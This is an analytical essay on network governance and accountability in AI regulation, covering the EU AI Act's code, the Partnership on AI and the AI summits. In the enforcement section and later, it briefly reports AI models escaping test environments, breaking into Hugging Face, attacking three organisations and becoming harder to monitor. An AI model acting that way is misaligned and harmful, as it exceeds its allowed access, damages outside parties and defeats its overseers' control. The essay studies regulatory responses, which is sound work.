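If the state has been hollowed out as far as Rhodes suggested, a government that depends this heavily on private organisations should struggle to direct them. Critics have long doubted that it has. Marinetto (2003), in *Governing beyond the Centre*, argued that Rhodes and his followers had exaggerated the weakness of British central government, which kept considerable resources and means of control. A government can hand a task to an agency or a partnership and keep the power to take it back.

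Davies and Spicer (2015), in *Interrogating networks*, object more generally to "excessive claims" about how widespread and effective networks are. They point out that governments, companies or local councils often create the bodies that researchers call networks. In partnerships in Dundee and Hull, Davies had found state managers shutting out dissent to deliver government policy more efficiently. In another study, members of healthcare networks carried on much as before and used the network largely to win legitimacy and resources from the government. Davies and Spicer conclude that if the members of such a body do not trust one another, something else must hold it together, such as command, resource dependence or self-interest.

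This evidence shows that some supposed networks are really hierarchies, but critical case studies cannot show how common these are. Davies and Spicer also leave much of Rhodes's theory unchallenged. They approve of the earlier work by Rhodes and David Marsh that described networks as structures of resource-dependent organisations, because it made power visible without claiming that networks were taking over. They conclude that most governing mixes hierarchy, markets and networks.

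Rhodes replied to critics in *Understanding Governance: Ten Years On* (2007). He accepted that the British centre could act decisively and sometimes got the results it intended. But he distinguished intervention from control. A minister may intervene constantly because earlier interventions did not work. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a long list of government powers as proof of control. It also makes the theory harder to test, because unless researchers check what the interventions achieved, both a passive government and a busy one can count as evidence of weakness.

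The political scientist Fritz Scharpf's idea of the shadow of hierarchy explains how a state can shape a negotiation without dictating its outcome. The participants negotiate voluntarily, but they know that the state could impose a binding rule if they fail. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) applies the idea to international talks on AI and concludes that states still make the decisive choices, even where companies and civil society take part. Applying the idea to the EU code extends it beyond the international talks that the paper covers.

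The shadow depends on whether companies believe the government can carry out its threat, as well as on how severe the threat is. Suppose a company expects a negotiated code to cost it 6 and an imposed rule to cost it 10. It will accept the code if it is sure that the rule would otherwise follow. If it thinks the chance of the rule is only 50 per cent, the expected cost of refusing is 5, so it will prefer to wait. With these numbers, it will accept only if it puts the chance above 60 per cent.

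In the EU's case, much of the threat had already become law. The Commission might not have written its own common rules if the drafting had failed, but the duties in the Act applied from 2 August 2025 either way, so companies were negotiating only over how to comply. This probably helps explain why so many signed, although some may also have wanted a good reputation or thought the code mostly described what they already did.

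Enforcement is the weak point. Companies have more reason to cooperate when the state might otherwise intervene, a threat known in network governance theory as the shadow of hierarchy. Resource dependence can make that threat less convincing, because a regulator may need a company's knowledge to prove a violation.

### Enforcement in late 2026

For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce the duties on model providers. That power began on 2 August 2026 for new models and begins a year later for models already on the market before August 2025. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that the AI Office can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine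 is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The requests showed that the office now expected providers to have prepared their documents and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. The voluntary code therefore has some force even over companies that refused to sign it.

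In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic also reported an incident that summer, in which its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies have signed the full code. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

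In October the Commission followed up with formal requests to both companies about the incidents. The AI Office had decided that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

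By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission might face a legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies that broadly.

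These events fit the shadow of hierarchy well. The regulator began with cooperation, made formal demands when voluntary disclosure fell short, and can go on to evaluations and fines. The events also support Rhodes's distinction between intervention and control. The Commission found out about the most serious known incidents because the companies disclosed them, and it is relying on the same companies to explain what happened. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. With that capacity, the EU would depend less on the companies' cooperation.

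On the main question, the code supports the critics more than it supports Rhodes. The network works under public authority. The Commission convened it, assessed the code it produced and can punish companies that break the underlying law. Rhodes's account of resource dependence still explains why the Commission needed a network and why its legal powers may be weaker in practice than they appear.

One part of the hollowing-out thesis also holds here. Rhodes counted the transfer of functions to European institutions as a loss for national governments, and the EU's central office has the direct power over model providers. Many national authorities are moving slowly even on the parts of the Act that they enforce themselves. Gao reports that only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. On this evidence, public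 authority over AI companies in Europe has moved to the EU level rather than disappeared.

### What earlier policy documents expected

A few years earlier, it was not obvious that AI policy would move towards a binding law with a negotiated code. Radu (2021), in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, analysed national AI strategies that twelve countries published between 2017 and 2019. The sample included Canada, France, Germany, China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and was limited to strategies available in English. Radu treats the strategies as examples of hybrid governance, in which public and private purposes mix within the same institutions. The paper draws on the distinction between hierarchies, markets and networks, but does not test Rhodes's theory or Provan and Kenis's.

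Ten of the twelve strategies, all but the Chinese and American ones, emphasised ethical principles, and the strategies generally put ethics ahead of binding rules. They also left unclear what governments and companies would each be responsible for, which Radu sees as deliberate. Industry representatives generally made up at least a third of the new oversight bodies. The South Korean committee had 25 members from the private sector and 5 from government.

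In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2021) examined 49 policy documents from the EU and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies, think tanks and civil society groups. The documents attributed some of AI's problems to the dominance of a few large companies and called for a more active state that would promote AI, protect people from its risks, help others to innovate, mediate between competing interests and involve the public. Ulnicane and colleagues found little in the documents about what to do if powerful interests captured the process or the participants could not agree.

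The ethics guidelines published in 2019 by the Commission's expert group on AI show why it mattered that the code had a law behind it. Industry representatives dominated the 52-member group, and critics dismissed the guidelines as "ethics washing", a way to delay binding rules. The Commission later convened another mixed group for the code, and companies again had close access. This time, however, companies that ignored their duties under the law risked a fine.

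Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, found more variation in a larger sample. They coded 1,829 policy measures in the strategies of 22 countries and the EU. Some governments relied mainly on markets and self-regulation, while others combined public investment with regulation. Djeffal and colleagues treat codes of conduct as a typical tool of a state that promotes self-regulation. The EU uses a similar tool within a regulatory system, a combination that their scheme allows. All three studies describe the intentions governments stated in policy documents, so they are better evidence of the thinking at the time than of how anyone governed AI.

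The United States is considering a more direct use of hierarchy. Members of Congress have proposed three major bills, none of them law, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas a company in the EU can release one without asking the Commission first.

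## Accountability in the Partnership on AI and the AI summits

Companies take part in the Partnership on AI and the AI summits voluntarily, so it is not obvious that anyone can hold them to account there. The Partnership is a non-profit organisation that brings companies together with civil society groups and researchers. The summits are a series of international meetings that governments have hosted since 2023. Neither has the European Commission's power to demand an explanation from an AI company and fine it for breaking the law.

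Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, which can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from a different body. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. Bovens argues that if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information.

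The definition excludes participation and mere transparency, which people often call accountability. Transparency alone is not enough, because a company can publish a report that nobody with power over the company examines. Participation does not count because people give their views before a decision, while an actor accounts for its conduct afterwards.

Networks make each step harder. First, outsiders often cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Writing about large public organisations, Bovens suggests four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or any of its members, or it can judge each person on their own contribution. The first two are difficult to apply to a loose network, which has no legal existence and no head, and the third would unfairly punish one member for what fifty did. Judging each member separately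 is fairer, but it requires information that outsiders often lack.

In *Accountability and Multi-level Governance*, Papadopoulos (2010) adds that network members often negotiate informally and in private because this makes compromise easier. Including more organisations makes a network more representative but makes it harder to see who is responsible for a decision. Networks also have weak links to elected bodies. Officials usually choose the participants and the agenda, and parliaments often lack the time and expertise to check the results. Participating companies answer mainly to their shareholders, campaign groups to their donors and members, and experts to their professions.

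Provan and Kenis noticed a related weakness inside networks, where members have little formal accountability for network-level goals. A hospital director may lose her job over the hospital's deficit, but probably not over a local health network's failure to prevent falls among elderly people.

### The Partnership on AI

Large technology companies launched the Partnership in September 2016. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* also credits civil society and academic representatives with helping to found it, but its early funding came from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic, joined its first board, as Campus Technology reported in *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017).

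The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. The board approves the overall strategy and decides which organisations can join, but directors do not decide the conclusions of individual projects. Otherwise, a company's representative could block research that threatened the company's profits.

Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists about 140 partners. They include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, UNICEF and South Korea's AI safety institute. Anthropic and xAI are not on the list.

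In Provan and Kenis's terms, the Partnership resembles a network administrative organisation, and its 140 partners are far too many for shared governance. Like Sematech, it fits the category imperfectly because its staff also produce research. This classification is an interpretation, as the Partnership does not use the theory when describing its own governance.

Companies provided 53 per cent of the Partnership's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47 per cent. The main corporate contributions are not tied to particular projects, which makes it harder for a company to buy a convenient finding, but a company can still stop contributing if it dislikes the Partnership's direction.

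Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership in 2019. In *Artificial intelligence: we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It resigned in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it said that civil society's role was shrinking and that Access Now had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership to support one.

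The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* reports that Lyons pointed to Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to detect deepfakes. Lyons also believed that the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but had taken no position on it. Lyons said the organisation decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

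Lyons had a fair point about time, but outsiders could not check the claim of influence without knowing which companies had changed what. VentureBeat also found that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, a simple example of the problem of many hands.

The facial recognition dispute shows how little the partners agreed on. The ACLU was campaigning for bans while Amazon and Microsoft were selling the technology. Provan and Kenis say an administrative body needs moderately high consensus, and on this question the Partnership had almost none. It did take a stand on another issue, opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. Neither the letter nor Lyons's reply establishes that corporate funders were the reason for the Partnership's silence on facial recognition.

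Resigning was probably the strongest sanction Access Now could impose. It embarrassed the Partnership but had little effect on the companies, and Access Now lost its place in the discussions. A resignation by half the civil society partners would have been a much more serious threat.

No such mass departure followed. Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were members in 2020 and are missing from the latest list, which includes no explanation, but the ACLU and the free-expression group Article 19 are still there. Jerremy Holland, a research director at Apple, chaired the board in 2025, according to the annual report. In March 2026, Partnership on AI announced new board leaders from the BBC's research division, the bank Capital One and the non-profit sector.

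More importantly, some partners now report on what they do. Eighteen supporters of the Partnership's guidance on AI-generated media submitted case studies about applying it, and the Partnership published an analysis of them. This covers Bovens's first step, information, and perhaps some of the second, debate. The third, consequences, is still missing apart from embarrassment, because the Partnership cannot fine a company or stop it from releasing a product.

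### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a few more joined later. The original sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risk of severe harm would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

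The problem of many hands is fairly mild here, because each company made its own promise and anyone can see whether it has published a framework. But no forum had authority to judge the frameworks. Companies chose their own thresholds and could withhold commercially sensitive details. The commitments asked them to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in assessing risk.

Most of the leading American developers had published some form of framework by the Paris summit, while several other signatories had not. xAI published a draft, missed its own three-month target for a revised version and released one in August 2025. Journalists and a watchdog group criticised the delay. This criticism was an informal consequence in Bovens's terms, and it may have helped, but the summit series had no penalty of its own. A published framework also would not prove that a company had kept the harder promise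 to hold back a dangerous model, because proof requires evidence from inside the company.

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the focus of the AI summits shifted from the risks of advanced AI at the first meetings to the needs of poorer countries at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration, which has no mechanism for tracking voluntary commitments.

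Hickok and colleagues also criticise the series for having no central secretariat, no formal monitoring and no clear process for choosing hosts. Switzerland's turn to host in 2027 was confirmed only in New Delhi. These gaps matter for the Seoul promises because a new host has little reason to spend its summit asking about commitments companies made at an earlier one. A secretariat could keep a record, write to companies that fell short and publish their replies. It would still need governments, investors or customers to act on what it found.

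The Partnership on AI has announced a Progress Hub that will track actions from international summits and open to the public in spring 2027. The hub could make forgotten promises easier to find. However, several of the Seoul signatories are partners, and companies supply more than half of the Partnership's revenue. The hub will be most convincing if it publishes the evidence behind its assessments, so that readers don't have to rely on the Partnership's independence.

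EU law now provides some of the accountability that the Seoul commitments lack. The safety chapter of the EU code requires similar frameworks, and the AI Office can enforce the underlying duties, though only for companies under its jurisdiction.

### Who gets heard

Critics of multi-stakeholder bodies object to unequal influence as well as weak enforcement. In Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021), the researcher Nanjira Sambuli argues that funders shape the agenda. Participants can hardly be expected to strongly oppose the interests of a company that pays for them to attend. Small organisations also lack the staff to keep up with about 600 non-binding initiatives on technology, while a large company can send someone to each meeting that affects it.

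Funding is easier to document than influence, and being in the Partnership did not stop the ACLU from campaigning against facial recognition. Funding may have more effect on which subjects go unstudied. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that the Partnership had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, although it had started an initiative on sharing AI's economic benefits. That omission is consistent with Sambuli's criticism, but a young organisation with limited resources might also have had other reasons for it.

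At the summits, participation can lend legitimacy without giving participants much influence. Before the New Delhi meeting, India's government set up working groups. It also put civil society sessions on the main programme and opened the event to the public. But civil society representatives could not attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were there. Hickok and colleagues found little connection between the public discussions and the final decisions. Civil society groups similarly complained of unequal access during the drafting of the EU code.

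Hickok and colleagues have a stake in this argument because they work for two organisations that held a side event for more than 400 people in New Delhi and want civil society to help set the agenda. Still, their more specific complaints are easy to check. A future host could publish the proposals it receives, explain which ones it accepted and let the people who made them respond.

### Can a network be made democratic?

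The Danish political scientists Eva Sørensen and Jacob Torfing reject simply returning decisions to parliament as a solution. In *Making Governance Networks Democratic* (2004), they call it a myth that members of parliament can make sound decisions without help from the rest of society. They do not see networks as a cure for democracy's problems or as a threat to democracy.

They propose anchoring networks in democratic institutions and rules. *Measuring the Democratic Anchorage of Governance Networks* (Fotel, Sørensen and Torfing, 2008) sets out four anchors and applies them to a network involved in plans for a bridge between Denmark and Germany. The table extends the anchors to the Partnership and the summits.

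| Anchor | Partnership on AI | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Elected politicians control the network | No; company and non-profit directors approve the strategy | Partly; governments run the meetings, but not all of them are democracies |
| Participants represent their own members | Some campaign groups and professional bodies do | Hosts largely decide how civil society takes part |
| The network answers to the citizens of a territory | No particular territory | Governments answer to their own citizens, if to anyone |
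| Participants follow agreed democratic rules | Equal board seats, but most partners have none | No standard way to turn contributions into decisions |

Fotel and colleagues argue that the anchors can make up for one another's weaknesses. The summits test that argument, because their strongest anchor is political control and the host government used it to limit who could attend. Better rules, such as a published procedure for deciding who can attend and speak, would help.

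The territorial anchor is harder to repair because a model released in California can affect people almost anywhere, whereas the people affected by a bridge mostly live in two countries. National parliaments could question their own ministers about what they agreed at a summit, but this would leave out people whose governments were absent or are not accountable to them.

Another reply is that members of a network can hold one another to account. An organisation that breaks its word may lose its partners' trust or its place in the network. AI companies are well equipped to judge one another, since they know enough to spot a weak safety framework that a minister might accept. But Papadopoulos warns that members who become too close may stop criticising one another, and that their control over one another cannot replace control of the network as a whole. Rival companies may also share an interest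 in keeping standards low.

Competition limits what peers can do even when they agree. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies acknowledged that capabilities were improving too quickly and that none of them could slow down alone. Each could criticise the others, but a company that acted on the criticism risked falling behind.

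### Who can impose consequences?

Defenders of networks can fairly point out that hierarchies fail too. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it did not use its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

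These failures show that legal powers are not enough, but they don't show that networks would have done better. After a regulator fails, the public can ask it why it did not use its powers, whereas there is no responsible authority to ask when a company breaks a Seoul commitment.

*Accountability as a function of power relationships in public governance networks* (Eckersley, Lakoma and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for both kinds of failure. It draws on Rhodes's early work on resource dependence to argue that a forum needs resources before it can hold anyone to account. These include legal authority, information, expert staff and the ability to switch suppliers. The council in the home-care example lacked the last of these.

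Eckersley and colleagues propose that accountability takes different forms depending on who controls the resources. If an authority controls most of them, it can monitor and punish. If a small group of organisations controls them, accountability runs in several directions and becomes confused. If resources are shared across society, participants can rely more on informal accountability and learning from one another. They offer these propositions for future research and did not test them.

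Advanced AI resembles the second situation, because a few companies control the models and most of the knowledge about them. Yet the Partnership and the summits rely mainly on discussion, voluntary reports and shared learning, which suit the third situation. This mismatch would explain why Access Now could learn from its fellow partners, as its letter acknowledged, but not change the companies.

Rosenbacke and colleagues apply a similar idea to individual companies, using Bovens's work and the theory of polycentric governance but not network governance theory. In their account, AI companies can build and release models, outside evaluators can inspect the models and issue warnings, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. That would greatly improve the first two of Bovens's steps, but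 the evaluators still could not stop anything.

The paper therefore proposes placing supervisors inside the companies and paying them from a pooled fund, so that no company pays its own supervisor. The supervisors could take a concern to senior managers, then to the company's board, and then to an independent body. They could also halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set amount of computing power. Contracts could grant these powers at first, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think a law would eventually be necessary, since a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract.

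Their evidence is suggestive at best. They collected fifty older mechanisms for saying no, such as juries and product recalls, but they chose the examples themselves, so the collection cannot show how often such mechanisms work. Three of them also work on tools for the kind of decision review the group recommends. A supervisor can act only on what people notice. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from its escaped AI agents in May 2026, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

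The New York clearing house came close to being a network that could punish its members. The city's banks ran it to settle payments among themselves before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined its books and published the results, and it could suspend or expel a bank that failed the examination. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. An AI company that leaves the Partnership on AI or ignores a summit loses some goodwill, but it can keep training and selling models.

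Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business with an AI company. This would use resource dependence to hold AI companies accountable, because they need money and computing power. It might be difficult to arrange, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest cloud providers and also develop AI models that would come under the same supervision.
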